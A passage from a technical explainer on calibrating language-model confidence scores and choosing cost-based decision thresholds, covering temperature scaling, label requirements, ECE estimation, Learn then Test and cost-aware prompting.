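| Social-science texts | 2 to 6 | 0.290 | 0.125 | 0.295 | 0.138 |
| Requests to a virtual assistant | 150 | 0.090 | 0.254 | 0.051 | 0.377 |

The shipped temperatures helped when there were few options but did a lot of harm when there were 150. Rafe and Das conclude that a temperature fitted on questions with few options doesn't transfer to long lists.

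The same temperature lowers the top option's probability more when there are more options. Suppose the top option has a probability of 0.9 and the others share the rest equally. A temperature of 2.3 lowers 0.9 to 0.72 with two options, 0.58 with four, and 0.13 with 150, because each of the 149 weak options gains a little and the gains add up. Real models don't spread the remainder so evenly, so the effect is usually smaller. But the larger Kev chose the right one of 150 options 85% of the time, and softening its probabilities made it badly underconfident. A program with a threshold of 0.9 would send many of its correct answers to reviewers.

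Training on the task didn't prevent miscalibration. Kev's developers list Banking77, a set of banking queries with 77 possible intents, among the model's training data, but the larger Kev as shipped still had an ECE of 0.243 on it. Another model, decider-2b, ships with a milder temperature of 1.30 and had an ECE of 0.030 on the same dataset.

If the provider publishes the temperature and returns unrounded probabilities, the user can undo the temperature scaling. The larger Kev's temperature is 2.30, so raising each of its probabilities to the power 2.30 and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the probabilities at T = 1. The user can then fit a new temperature T. Using the power 2.30/T instead undoes the old temperature and applies the new one in a single step. Jev's users have neither the temperature nor unrounded probabilities, so they can only fit a further correction on top. Jev may need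 one on some tasks, since its ECE was 0.251 on the social-science texts, compared with 0.033 on the workflows and 0.032 on the assistant requests.

Laya's opposite errors on long and short lists also seem to come largely from its shipped temperatures. According to Khan and Misri, the released file sets a temperature of 1.76 for lists of three to five options and 0.10 for lists of eleven or more. The software has a minimum of 0.5, so it uses 0.5 for the long lists, which still doubles their logits. Combining these values with Khan and Misri's fitted corrections shows that the original logits needed a temperature of about 1.3 for the short lists and between 1.1 and 2.1 for the long ones. The corrections the two groups needed were therefore much closer before the software applied the shipped temperatures.

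Released calibration software can also contain steps that make thresholds meaningless. The software from Geuter and colleagues applies its temperatures, then moves any yes/no probability between 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.199 or 0.801, whichever is nearer. A calibrated probability of 0.55 therefore becomes 0.801. On a cheap order, where the threshold is 0.75, the program would act on that answer at an expected cost of 1.8 units, although a review costs only 1. Using cost-based thresholds with this software requires removing that step.

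Refitting on one's own labeled data solves the problem only for similar data. Khan and Misri's questions came from seven test sets. When they fitted the group temperatures on six sets and applied them to the seventh, the average ECE over the groups fell from 0.143 to 0.099, compared with 0.073 when they split the questions at random. On two of the seven sets, the ECE rose. They repeated both tests on 33 versions of the model, most of which they had trained themselves. The temperatures helped 31 versions with random splits but only 21 when a whole set was held out.

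Rastogi and Saravia saw a similar difference in a small model they trained on 15 sources of questions. After calibration, its average ECE was 0.033 on new questions from those sources and 0.060 on five other sources.

Even a change in how messages are typed can worsen calibration. When Khan and Misri converted messages to capital letters, Laya's accuracy fell from 68% to 50%, and the average ECE over the groups rose from 0.170 to 0.260. Histogram binning fitted on the original messages lowered the ECE to 0.169, and a correction fitted on the capitalised messages lowered it to 0.116. They also cite work by Santillana, in which a security model's ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.40 as its data changed over time.

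### Confidence that says little about which answers are right

A model can be well calibrated and still be almost useless to the program using it. Rafe and Das tested the multilingual version of Laya on the 150-option requests, where the list of options was too long for its input limit, and it chose the right option 0.5% of the time. After temperature scaling, its ECE was 0.010, one of the lowest in the comparison, because it assigned tiny probabilities to answers that were almost always wrong.

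Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, describe a less extreme case. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and rewarded only right answers. They then gave it four-option medical exam questions and asked it to state its confidence. They wanted to find a confidence threshold above which 75% of the answers would be right.

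There was no such threshold. Even among the answers with a stated confidence of 1, only 66.6% were right. Temperature scaling gave T ≈ 47.9, which lowered a confidence of 1 to about 0.62 and everything else to between 0.50 and 0.62. A program with a threshold of 0.9 would therefore accept no answers. Scaling also left the answers ranked in the same order, so it couldn't help Luo and colleagues reach their target.

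The temperature of 47.9 makes the overconfidence look more extreme than it was, because it depends on the number that replaced a stated confidence of 1 in the fit. That number must have been within about one ten-billionth of 1 for this temperature to reduce it to 0.62. If the program had used 0.99 instead, a temperature of 9.4 would have produced the same 0.62.

Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for deciding which answers to accept. That is true if the operator tunes a cutoff on labelled data, because then only the order of the answers matters, but it holds less well if the threshold comes from costs. On an ordinary order, acting on an answer that is right 66.6% of the time costs 3.34 units on average, while a review costs 1 unit. The program would act on every answer whose stated confidence is 1 unless the correction was applied,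 in which case it would request a review. Accepting no answers is the correct decision here because the stated confidence is so uninformative.

To automate more cases, the operator needs a better measure of confidence. Luo and colleagues propose training the model to rank its answers. Their method sorts a large batch of answers by stated confidence, then rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones by an equal amount that grows with the answer's rank. An answer in the middle of the ranking gains or loses about 0.69, and one ranked above 90% of the others gains or loses about 2.30. The model therefore does best by reserving high confidence for answers that are likely to be right.

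On questions where three differently trained models all succeeded or all failed, the model trained only for right answers had an average confidence of 1.00 when right and 0.98 when wrong, compared with 0.89 and 0.52 for the model trained to rank. On the medical questions, the ranking model reached the target, with 78.9% of its accepted answers right, but it accepted only 3% of the test questions (about 38). A third model, whose reward included a term for calibration, accepted 1.4% (about 18), and 72.2% of those answers were right. With so few accepted answers, the medical test is weak evidence about which model is better, and the other question sets provide stronger evidence.

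Sampling several answers can improve the ranking of confidence without retraining the model. Luo and colleagues also measured confidence by generating eight answers to each question and counting how many agreed. For the model trained only for right answers, this lowered the AURC on questions like those in its training from 0.56 to 0.37, better than the 0.44 that the ranking model achieved with stated confidence. Among the most confident tenth of answers, the share that were right rose from 45.5% to 78.5%. However, the program has to run the model eight times per question. A program with cost-based thresholds would also still have to calibrate the ranking model, whose ECE on those questions was 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the model trained for calibration.

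### How much regret can recalibration remove?

Before choosing a remedy, an operator would like to know whether the losses come from inaccurate probabilities or from a confidence measure that lumps good and bad cases together. Perez-Lebel and colleagues split the regret into these two parts. They compare the program with an ideal one that knows the true chance of being right for every single case:

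total regret = regret from miscalibration + regret from grouping

An accurate calibration map removes all the regret from miscalibration. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that no rule that uses only the reported probability can then do better than applying the cost-based threshold to the calibrated probability. The regret from grouping remains, because the model gives the same probability to cases with different true chances, and no temperature, intercept or adjusted cutoff can separate those cases.

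Miscalibration causes no regret on the 400 orders with a probability of 0.92, since 92% of the answers are right. Suppose the true chance is 0.98 for every order with a photo and 0.86 for every order without one. The ideal program would review the orders without photos, so acting on each one causes a regret of 10 × (0.90 − 0.86) = 0.4 units. Half of the orders have no photo, so the regret from grouping averages 0.2 units per order. If the true chances were 0.93 and 0.91, grouping would cause no regret, because the program should act on both kinds.

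Nobody can observe the true chance for an individual case, but it's possible to estimate how much the chances vary. One method takes cases with similar reported probabilities, divides them into regions with similar inputs, and compares the share of right answers in each region. Let q be the average true chance among cases with the same reported probability and V the variance of the true chances around it. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that the average regret from grouping in these cases is at least

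E × (V − V₀)

whenever V is larger than V₀. Here V₀ is (1 − q) × (q − τ) if q is above the threshold τ, and q × (τ − q) if it is below. Variation therefore matters most when the average lies close to the threshold. When q equals τ, V₀ is zero, and any variation at all causes regret.

For the 400 orders, V is 0.0036 and V₀ is 0.0016, so the guaranteed regret is only 0.02 units per order, a tenth of the actual regret. The bound can also equal the actual regret. If the medical answers with a stated confidence of 1 were ordinary orders, each either certainly right or certainly wrong, then with 66.6% of them right, V would be 0.222 and V₀ would be 0.156, which gives a bound of 0.67 units per case. The program would lose exactly this amount by reviewing the right answers, at 1 unit each, along with the wrong ones.

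If the two estimates show that most of the regret comes from miscalibration, the operator can stop after fitting a temperature or another calibration map. If most of it comes from grouping, the operator needs to use more information about each case, through multicalibration, a second model trained on top of the first, or fine-tuning. In Perez-Lebel and colleagues' experiments with language classifiers, the estimates identified the cases in which fine-tuning improved decisions more than recalibration could. Multicalibration also reduced regret more than ordinary calibration did, and it required fewer resources than fine-tuning.

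## How many labels does calibration need, and how should it be checked?

A few hundred labelled cases are usually enough to fit a temperature, but checking the corrected probabilities near a threshold can take thousands. Fitting uses every case to estimate a single number, while only the cases near the threshold help estimate how often answers there are right.

### Labels for fitting a temperature

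The worked example of temperature scaling had 200 labelled answers and a fitted T of 2.61. The curvature formula that Mattei and Loureiro derive for the NLL shows how precise that value is. By standard statistical theory, the standard error of 1/T is

1 / √(Σ zᵢ² × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ))

for yes/no questions, where zᵢ is the original logit of case i and pᵢ its corrected probability. For the 200 answers, the sum is 425 and the standard error is 0.049. Since 1/T is 0.383, the 95% interval runs from 0.288 to 0.478, which puts T between 2.1 and 3.5.

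The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of labels, with the same mix of answers. The last column shows how often answers with a corrected probability of 0.9 might be right, given the uncertainty in T.

| Labels | 95% interval for T | True rate of answers corrected to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.7 to 5.2 | 0.75 to 0.96 |
| 200 | 2.1 to 3.5 | 0.84 to 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 to 2.9 | 0.88 to 0.92 |
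| 5,000 | 2.5 to 2.7 | 0.89 to 0.91 |

In the example, fitting a temperature on just 50 labels would remove most of the miscalibration. On average, a temperature fitted on n labels gives an NLL about 1 / (2n) higher than the best possible temperature does. The correction lowered the NLL by 0.242, so fitting on 50 labels would lose about 0.01 of that, or 4%, and fitting on 200 would lose 1%. These figures assume that a single temperature is the right form of correction.

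Across published results, the first few labels improve calibration the most. Khan and Misri varied the number of labels per group of questions. Average ECE across groups was 0.143 without correction, 0.089 with temperatures fitted on 10 labels per group, and 0.078 with 320. Platt scaling needed about 20 labels per group to do comparably well, histogram binning 40, and isotonic regression 80. With 40 or more labels per group, Platt scaling did better than temperature scaling, and its ECE was 0.046 with 320.

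*Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026) reports a similar test on an image classifier. With 250 labels, the ECE after temperature scaling averaged 0.0244, and with 5,000 it was 0.0106. Twenty times as many labels should make T about 4.5 times as precise, but the ECE fell only by a factor of 2.3. This is expected because the ECE also includes noise from the test images and any errors that a temperature can't correct.

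According to *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), scaling methods need a number of labels proportional to 1/ε² to reduce calibration error to ε, if some correction of the chosen form can achieve that error. Histogram binning needs a number proportional to B/ε², where B is the number of bins, because it estimates a separate rate for each bin.

Accurate models need more labels, because the sample used for fitting must include some mistakes. If a model is right 98% of the time, a sample of 50 answers has a 36% chance of containing no mistakes. If it contains none, the fitted temperature T falls to zero. Sharma and colleagues discard any fit for which all the answers were right.

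### Labels for checking a threshold

Suppose the parcel company wants to know whether answers with a corrected probability of about 0.9 are right 90% of the time. If it labels n such answers and the true rate is q, the standard error of the observed accuracy is √(q × (1 − q) / n). With q = 0.9 and 100 answers, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 6 points on either side. An observed accuracy of 90% would then be compatible with a true rate of 84%, at which acting on an ordinary order costs 1.6 units instead of 1. Narrowing the interval to 2 points on either side requires labeling 0.09 × (1.96 / 0.02)², or about 865, answers.

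The costs determine how narrow the interval should be. On an ordinary order, a 2-point error in the accuracy estimate changes the expected cost of acting by 0.2 units, a fifth of the cost of a review. On an expensive order, a 0.2-point error has the same effect. The table shows how many labels it takes to estimate the cost of acting to within 0.2 units.

| Order | Threshold | Margin in accuracy | Labels near the threshold |
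|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 0.75 | ±5 points | 289 |
| Ordinary | 0.90 | ±2 points | 865 |
| Expensive | 0.99 | ±0.2 points | 9,508 |

In general, the number of labels needed is about 96 × (E − 1), where E is the cost of a wrong action divided by the cost of a review. The company may settle for showing that accuracy is at least 99%, which takes 299 correct answers in a row. But a model with 99.5% accuracy has only a 22% chance of getting all 299 right.

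These numbers include only answers near the threshold. If 5% of all answers have a corrected probability between 0.88 and 0.92, a random sample would need about 17,300 answers to include 865 in that range. But the company knows every answer's probability before it labels anything, so it can label only the answers in that range. This doesn't bias the check as long as the company chooses at random within the range.

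With 1,000 labels, the fitted temperature gave a far narrower interval than this, about 2 points on either side for an answer corrected to 0.9. That precision depends on the assumption that the same T applies everywhere, which only a direct check near the threshold can test.

### Why ECE is too high in small samples

If a model is perfectly calibrated and gives 100 answers a probability of 0.9, it will rarely get exactly 90 right. It might get 87 or 93, and both count as a gap of 0.03 because ECE ignores the direction. The average gap is 0.024, although the true calibration error is zero. If the answers were spread over ten bins of ten, all with probabilities close to 0.9, the average would be about 0.07. With M equally full bins and n answers, the ECE of a perfectly calibrated model is roughly

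0.8 × √(M × v / n)

where v is the average of c × (1 − c) over the confidences c. Four times as many answers halve it, and four times as many bins double it.

An ECE therefore means little until we compare it with what a perfectly calibrated model would score on the same sample. A short simulation gives that figure:

1. Keep the confidences exactly as the model reported them.
2. Mark each answer as right or wrong at random, with the confidence as the probability of being right.
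3. Calculate the ECE with the same bins as before.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times, and note the average and the value that only 5% of the runs exceed.

Sharma and colleagues divide the observed ECE by the average from 200 such runs. The ratio is about 1 for a calibrated model but can reach about 1.5 by chance. The hypothetical model in the first section had an ECE of 0.105 on 100 answers. A calibrated model with the same confidences would have an average ECE of 0.047 and would exceed roughly 0.085 one time in twenty, so the hypothetical model was probably miscalibrated.

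Khan and Misri ran the simulation for each of their groups:

| Type of question | Answers | ECE | Exceeded by a calibrated model 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of 3 to 5 options | 681 | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| Lists of 12 options | 270 | 0.225 | 0.036 |
| Ratings | 89 | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Yes/no | 25 | 0.154 | 0.195 |

The ratings and yes/no questions have much higher ECEs than the short lists, but chance could explain both. Only the long lists are clearly miscalibrated.

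The same comparison applies to the best-known result in the field, from 2017, when Guo and colleagues reduced a ResNet's ECE to 1.26% on 10,000 photos, using 15 bins. The formula above gives an average ECE of up to about 1.4% for a perfectly calibrated model with the same accuracy. The remaining error could therefore be entirely noise, and the small difference from vector scaling (1.32%) is not evidence that either method is better.

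Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, makes a similar point about these experiments and estimates how precisely ECE can be measured on common benchmarks. On the 14,042 questions of MMLU, Wang puts the limit at about 0.028, compared with 0.006 for accuracy. The theory behind the ECE limit gives the rate at which it shrinks as questions are added, but not the constant factor, so 0.028 is only a rough guide.

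Changing the number of bins also changes the ECE. Khan and Misri's average of 0.143 was computed with ten bins; it would have been 0.133 with five and 0.156 with twenty. More bins add noise, while fewer let opposite errors cancel within a bin. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) measured the bias on simulated data with a known calibration error and found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size. Plaud and colleagues set the number of bins to the cube root of the number of cases, which gives 10 bins for 1,000 cases and 20 for 8,000. Even then, the error bound they cite implies that halving the error of the estimate takes about eight times as many cases.

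*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* points out that the calibration error of scaling methods is also hard to measure, because they give almost every case its own probability. Any estimate of the error has to average over a range of probabilities, where errors can cancel. The paper proposes fitting a scaling method first and then giving all the cases in each bin the same probability, which one can check directly.

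Silva Filho and colleagues recommend reporting proper scores such as NLL or the Brier score alongside ECE. Proper scores need no bins, and their average over a random test set is an unbiased estimate of the score on new cases. They also penalize a model that gets a low ECE by giving every answer the same probability. For yes/no questions, temperature scaling doesn't change how cases rank by probability, so any true improvement in NLL comes from better calibration.

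### A procedure for fitting and checking

1. Draw a random sample from the traffic the system will handle, label it, and split it into a fitting set and a test set.
2. Fit T on the fitting set.
3. On the test set, plot accuracy against corrected probability around each threshold, with 95% intervals.
4. Calculate what the program's decisions would have cost on the test set at the actual cost ratios, with and without the correction.
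5. Repeat the procedure when the model, the prompt or the traffic changes.

In the first step, the company has to label some of the cases that the program would handle alone. Reviewers already label cases, but the program sends them only those below the threshold, so their labels don't cover the answers it acts on. With instance-wise thresholds, their labels also overrepresent expensive orders.

The split should keep near-duplicates, such as messages from one customer or one template, on the same side. Otherwise the test set contains near-copies of the cases used for fitting. Testing on the fitting cases is worse, especially for flexible methods. The table shows the average ECE over Khan and Misri's groups in both situations. The last column averages over ten random splits.

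| Method, fitted per group | Tested on the fitting cases | Tested on other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.074 | 0.078 |
| Platt scaling | 0.035 | 0.046 |
| Histogram binning | 0.000 | 0.076 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.000 | 0.074 |

Histogram binning has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero on the cases used to fit it, because it replaces each probability with the accuracy of the fitting cases in the same bin. A single split can also be misleading. Isotonic regression had an ECE of 0.108 on the first split.

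If there are too few cases for two sets, cross-fitting makes better use of them. The company divides the cases into five parts, fits T on four of them, corrects the fifth, and rotates until every case has a corrected probability from a fit that didn't include it. It then uses all the cases to fit the T it will deploy.

Silva Filho and colleagues advise plotting each point at the average reported probability in its bin. Placing it at the bin's centre can make a calibrated model look wrong by up to half the bin's width. If the company has enough labels, it should also draw separate plots for cheap and expensive orders, because errors in the two groups can cancel out in a combined plot.

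The cost calculation is the most direct test, but a few expensive mistakes can decide the outcome. When Brom and Weigang corrected the English version of Laya, for example, four extra mistakes in 1,000 requests were enough to raise the cost by 0.18 per request. A count of four has a standard error of about two. At 100 units per mistake, that is 0.20 per request, which is more than the increase. Sharma and colleagues handle such comparisons with a paired bootstrap, redrawing the test cases with replacement 10,000 times and recalculating the difference each time.

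### Labels from another model

Labelling thousands of cases is expensive, so developers often have a language model do it. The measured accuracy is then the rate at which two models agree, which can be lower or higher than the true accuracy.

If the labelling model gets 5% of yes/no questions wrong, independently of the deployed model's mistakes, answers that are right 99% of the time will agree with the labels only 94.1% of the time, and even perfect answers will agree only 95% of the time. A correction that matched these labels would never produce a probability as high as 0.99, so the program would send every expensive order to a reviewer.

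Mistakes that both models make are more dangerous because they inflate the apparent accuracy. Suppose the deployed model is right on 80 of 100 answers, and the labelling model repeats 10 of its 20 mistakes. The deployed model then appears to be 90% accurate. For ordinary orders, the program therefore treats these answers as borderline between acting and review, although acting on one actually costs 2 units on average and a review costs 1.

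Khan and Misri's data came entirely from language models. Qwen3.8-27B wrote each message to fit a chosen label, then labelled it again without seeing the first label, and the researchers dropped messages whose two labels differed. A second model agreed with 94% to 99% of the remaining labels, depending on the dataset. Keeping only the cases on which both models agreed barely changed the average ECE, from 0.143 to 0.138 before correction and from 0.073 to 0.070 after it. This is some evidence that random labelling errors had little effect on the results, but the comparison can't detect mistakes that both models make. Dropping disagreements also removes ambiguous messages, which real customers send, so accuracy in use may be lower.

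Wang proves that no method can verify calibration in general without true labels. A model could give the same answers with the same probabilities in two situations but be right 90% of the time in one and 60% in the other, and its outputs would not reveal the difference. Wang concludes that another model's judgements contain no information about calibration, but this holds only if nothing is known about that model's accuracy. A company can estimate how often the judging model is wrong near each threshold by having people label a random subset of cases there.

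### When to refit

A new model or prompt requires a new fit, even if the change looks minor. When Sharma and colleagues reworded the rule for setting a ticket's priority without changing its meaning, Jev's accuracy varied by 24 percentage points. The right answers to the saved cases stay the same after such a change, so the company only has to run the new version on them and fit T again.

Providers can also change a hosted model without the user noticing. Sharma and colleagues ran a fixed set of 200 cases at the start of each session with Jev and compared the results with those of the last accepted run. They never combined results from before and after a detected change.

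A fixed set of labelled cases can't reveal changes in new cases. Monitoring the probabilities on new cases will reveal some changes, such as a sudden increase in uncertain answers, but the model may also become less accurate while its probabilities look the same. To detect this, the company has to keep labelling a small random sample of new cases, including some that the program handled without review.

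## What are the alternatives to calibrating first?

A company can skip calibration in three ways. It can use its labelled cases to find the cutoff with the lowest total cost, choose a cutoff that guarantees a certain accuracy among the answers it accepts, or describe the costs to the model and let the model decide. Both cutoffs work even if the probabilities are inaccurate, as long as right answers tend to have higher probabilities than wrong ones. A model that makes the decision still relies on its own estimate of the probability, so miscalibration can cause bad decisions.

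### Tuning a cutoff on labelled cases

To tune a cutoff, the company calculates what each possible cutoff would have cost on a set of labelled answers and chooses the one with the lowest cost. A single cutoff can compensate even for a constant offset, which temperature scaling cannot correct.

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) suggests this approach for hospitals that use language models to decide which patients need emergency care. Most of the models tested gave poorly calibrated probabilities but ranked patients well, with AUROCs from 0.95 to 0.99 on the main set of cases. A hospital could have clinicians review a modest sample of local cases and state how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral. It could then search for the cutoff that best fits this ratio. Yamin and colleagues add that the cutoff stays valid only while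 the relation between estimated risk and actual outcomes is stable, so the hospital may have to repeat the search periodically.

Tuning becomes unreliable when the decision depends on a few rare errors. Suppose the parcel company is tuning a cutoff for expensive orders, where a wrong action costs as much as 100 reviews. It has 100 labelled answers with probabilities just below the current cutoff. If 2% of such answers are wrong, acting on them costs, on average, twice as much as reviewing them. But there is a 13% chance that all 100 labelled answers are right, in which case the search would lower the cutoff to include them.

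On ordinary orders, a wrong action costs as much as ten reviews, so when 20% of the answers are wrong, acting costs twice as much as reviewing. Acting would look cheaper only if the 100 labelled answers contained fewer than ten mistakes, which has a probability of about 0.2%. This difference helps explain why the tuned cutoff did worse than the computed threshold in Brom and Weigang's cost experiment when a wrong action cost as much as 100 reviews.

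If costs vary from order to order, all the cutoffs for expensive orders would depend on the same few mistakes. Tuning is better when there is one stable cost ratio and the labelled data contain many mistakes near the cutoff, especially if the distortion is too irregular for a simple calibration formula.

### Learn then Test

Sometimes a company has to promise a customer or regulator that, say, at least 95% of its automated decisions are right. Brom and Weigang explain why the obvious method, taking the lowest cutoff at which 95% of the accepted labelled answers are right, breaks this promise about half the time. The search stops where the observed accuracy is just high enough, so the true accuracy is close to 95% and about as likely to be below it as above it.

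Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, solve this problem by treating each cutoff as a hypothesis to test. For accuracy among accepted answers, the procedure is:

1. Choose the accuracy to promise, here 95%, and an acceptable risk of breaking the promise, here 5%. List the candidate cutoffs from highest to lowest before looking at the labelled data.
2. At the highest cutoff, count how many labelled answers the program would accept and how many of those are wrong.
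3. Calculate the p-value, which is the probability of seeing so few mistakes if 5% of accepted answers were wrong in the long run.
4. If the p-value is at most 0.05, approve the cutoff and test the next one down. Otherwise, stop.
5. Use the lowest approved cutoff. If even the highest one fails, automate nothing.

The table shows how this might work for the parcel company.

| Cutoff | Accepted | Wrong | Accuracy | p-value | Result |
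|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 99% | 0.037 | approve |
| 0.97 | 200 | 4 | 98% | 0.026 | approve |
| 0.95 | 300 | 9 | 97% | 0.065 | stop |
| 0.90 | 400 | 20 | 95% | 0.56 | not tested |

The procedure rejects the cutoff of 0.95, even though 97% of the answers accepted at that cutoff are right, because so few mistakes could too easily be due to luck. The company therefore uses 0.97, which automates half as many decisions as the 0.90 cutoff that the obvious method would choose.

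Testing the cutoffs in a fixed order keeps the overall risk at 5%. Suppose some of the candidate cutoffs have a true accuracy below 95%. Because the procedure stops at the first failure, it can choose one of these only if it approves the highest of them, and the probability of that is at most 5%. Without a fixed order, the company would need a stricter limit for each test. Dividing the 5% risk equally among four cutoffs gives a limit of 0.0125, and none of the cutoffs in the table would pass.

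The guarantee doesn't depend on how well calibrated the model is, but it does assume that labelled and future cases are independent draws from the same distribution. It also needs enough labels. Even a cutoff with no observed mistakes can pass only if it accepts at least 59 labelled answers for a target of 95%, or 299 for a target of 99%. When Brom and Weigang used 250 labelled requests and a target of 99%, Learn then Test approved no cutoff for any model. The obvious method still chose cutoffs, which missed the target in 50% to 65% of the trials.

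### How often the promises held

Brom and Weigang compared the two methods in 190 evaluations of Jev and Laya, covering many languages and several kinds of question. In each evaluation, they treated a fixed set of labelled items, usually 2,000, as the whole population. They drew thousands of random calibration samples from it, chose a cutoff on each sample, and checked the accuracy of the accepted answers on the full set. They counted a method's guarantee as broken if the accuracy was below the target in clearly more than 5% of the samples.

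Cutoffs chosen by observed accuracy failed to meet the guarantee in 147 of the 190 evaluations, while those chosen by Learn then Test met it in all of them. The table shows how many evaluations each method passed and how many answers per 1,000 it accepted on average.

| Model | Evaluations | Passed, observed accuracy | Passed, Learn then Test | Accepted, observed accuracy | Accepted, Learn then Test |
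|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 18 | 5 | 18 | 659 | 478 |
| Laya as released | 82 | 5 | 82 | 277 | 89 |
| Laya after further training | 90 | 32 | 90 | 737 | 652 |

The guarantee only slightly reduces the number of accepted answers when the model is accurate, but with the released versions of Laya, the program accepts fewer than a third as many answers as it would without the guarantee. A method that accepts no answers also counts as meeting the guarantee. Learn then Test passed every time this way when the models rated the truth of political claims on six levels.

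Brom and Weigang also tried a Bayesian rule that keeps searching below the first cutoff that fails. It accepted more answers than Learn then Test in 128 of the 190 evaluations, but it isn't guaranteed to meet the target. It missed the target in one evaluation, and six others were inconclusive.

These evaluations satisfy the assumption that calibration cases and later cases come from the same population. When Brom and Weigang instead checked the cutoffs on about 3,000 new requests per language from the same dataset, Learn then Test failed to meet its guarantee in two of six cases. In the worse case, a version of Laya was right on 97.5% of the original requests and 96.5% of the new ones. That small drop was enough to violate a guarantee of 99% in 30% of the samples.

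Cutoffs were less reliable when the language changed. Brom and Weigang chose a cutoff for Jev on English requests, aiming for 95% accuracy on the requests it accepted, and applied it to translations for 51 other locales. It met the target in 8 of them, whichever method had chosen the cutoff. In English, the program accepted more than 99% of the requests and got 96.2% of those right, so its accuracy could fall by only 1.2 percentage points before it missed the target. It met the target in every locale where Jev's accuracy fell by at most 1.1 points and missed it in all the others.

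Jev's ECE stayed between 0.009 and 0.030 in all of these locales, so a cost-based threshold might have worked better after the change. If a request is harder for a calibrated model in Swahili, the model outputs a lower probability, and a threshold of 0.9 may then send the request to a person. The English cutoff was so permissive that the program kept accepting nearly everything. However, Brom and Weigang did not compare costs across the locales, and a low ECE doesn't rule out large errors near a threshold.

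Typing errors could also invalidate the guarantee. In tests with random typos, alone or combined with other changes such as missing punctuation, cutoffs chosen on clean text failed for Jev in 9 of 12 conditions. The calibration sample therefore has to include the languages and kinds of messy text the program will receive.

### Why the guarantee doesn't cover a single case

A 95% guarantee applies to the average accuracy of all accepted answers. Suppose the program accepts 1,000 answers, of which 900 come from a group that is right 97% of the time and 100 from a group that is right 80% of the time. The overall accuracy is 95.3%, which meets the guarantee. But on ordinary orders, acting on one of the 100 weaker answers has an expected cost of 2 units, while a review costs 1. On expensive orders, even the stronger answers should go to a reviewer, because acting on one has an expected cost of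 3 units.

The 5% risk in Learn then Test is the probability that the calibration sample was misleading enough to produce a cutoff for which the promise doesn't hold. It isn't the risk for an individual decision either. With such a cutoff, the promise fails for the whole stream of decisions until the company chooses a new one.

Calibration covers narrower groups, such as all answers with a probability of about 0.97, but it can't guarantee that any single answer is correct either. Jev reported a probability of 1.00 for its answers to 728 Portuguese requests, and four were wrong.

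Learn then Test is the better choice when the requirement is an error rate, as in a contract that specifies 95% accuracy. If the company is free to choose the target, it still has to use the costs to decide what accuracy to promise.

A company can also combine the two approaches. The framework of Angelopoulos and colleagues can limit the average of any bounded loss. The parcel company could therefore calibrate the model, compute a threshold for each order from that order's costs, and test whether the average cost per order stays below a chosen limit. The thresholds would then reflect each order's costs, though the limit would still apply only to the average.

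### Telling the model the costs

A program can put the costs in the prompt and ask the model for a decision, instead of comparing a probability with a threshold. Yamin and colleagues tested how well this works for emergency triage, using 1,248 patient descriptions and six models from the GPT, Claude and DeepSeek families, each at three levels of reasoning. They asked the models for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, whether to send the patient to the emergency department.

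The second query either omitted the relative harm of the two errors or gave it as one of seven ratios, from a missed emergency being 100 times as bad as an unnecessary referral to the reverse. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad, the model should refer everyone whose probability of needing emergency care is above 1/11, or about 9%. The researchers worked out which ratio best explained each model's decisions, given its probabilities, and compared it with the ratio in the prompt.

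- **Followed the ratio closely:** GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning turned on, and GPT-5.4 even with minimal reasoning.
- **Moved in the right direction, but too little:** Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, especially at the most extreme ratios.
- **Barely moved:** GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models with reasoning off or at its minimum.

Giving the models the threshold itself instead of the cost ratio made little difference.

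Yamin and colleagues started from an earlier finding that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recognised only 48% of emergencies and unnecessarily referred about 10% of other patients. When they told GPT-5-mini, reportedly the service's underlying model, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. This comparison included only 64 emergencies, which probably represent just four medical situations, because the dataset has 16 versions of each description that vary details such as race and sex. On a broader set with 640 emergencies, the increase was roughly 30%, with slightly more unnecessary referrals.

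Following the stated costs does not correct miscalibration. If a model applies a cost ratio perfectly to its own inaccurate probabilities, it makes the same decisions as a program that applies the cost-based threshold to those probabilities without calibrating them first. The hospital can compensate by using its labelled cases to find the ratio that works best in the prompt, but this is also tuning.

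### When the model can decline to answer

Models have responded much less to stated penalties when choosing whether to answer a question. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost λ points, and abstaining scored zero. They varied λ from 0.1 to 100. A model should answer only if its probability of being right is at least λ / (1 + λ), which is 0.91 for a penalty of 10 points and 0.99 for a penalty of 100.

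The models hardly ever abstained, even at the highest penalties on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set of questions. Telling them to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if a program had applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence. The table shows some of the average scores on these questions for penalties of 10 or more, divided by 1 + λ to make them comparable across penalties.

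| Model | Model decides | Program applies the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | −0.610 | −0.033 |

The program's decisions scored higher than the model's own for all ten models, but none of the scores reached zero, the score for never answering. The stated confidences were far too high, and Wang and colleagues did not calibrate them. With well-calibrated confidences, applying the threshold should not score below zero on average.

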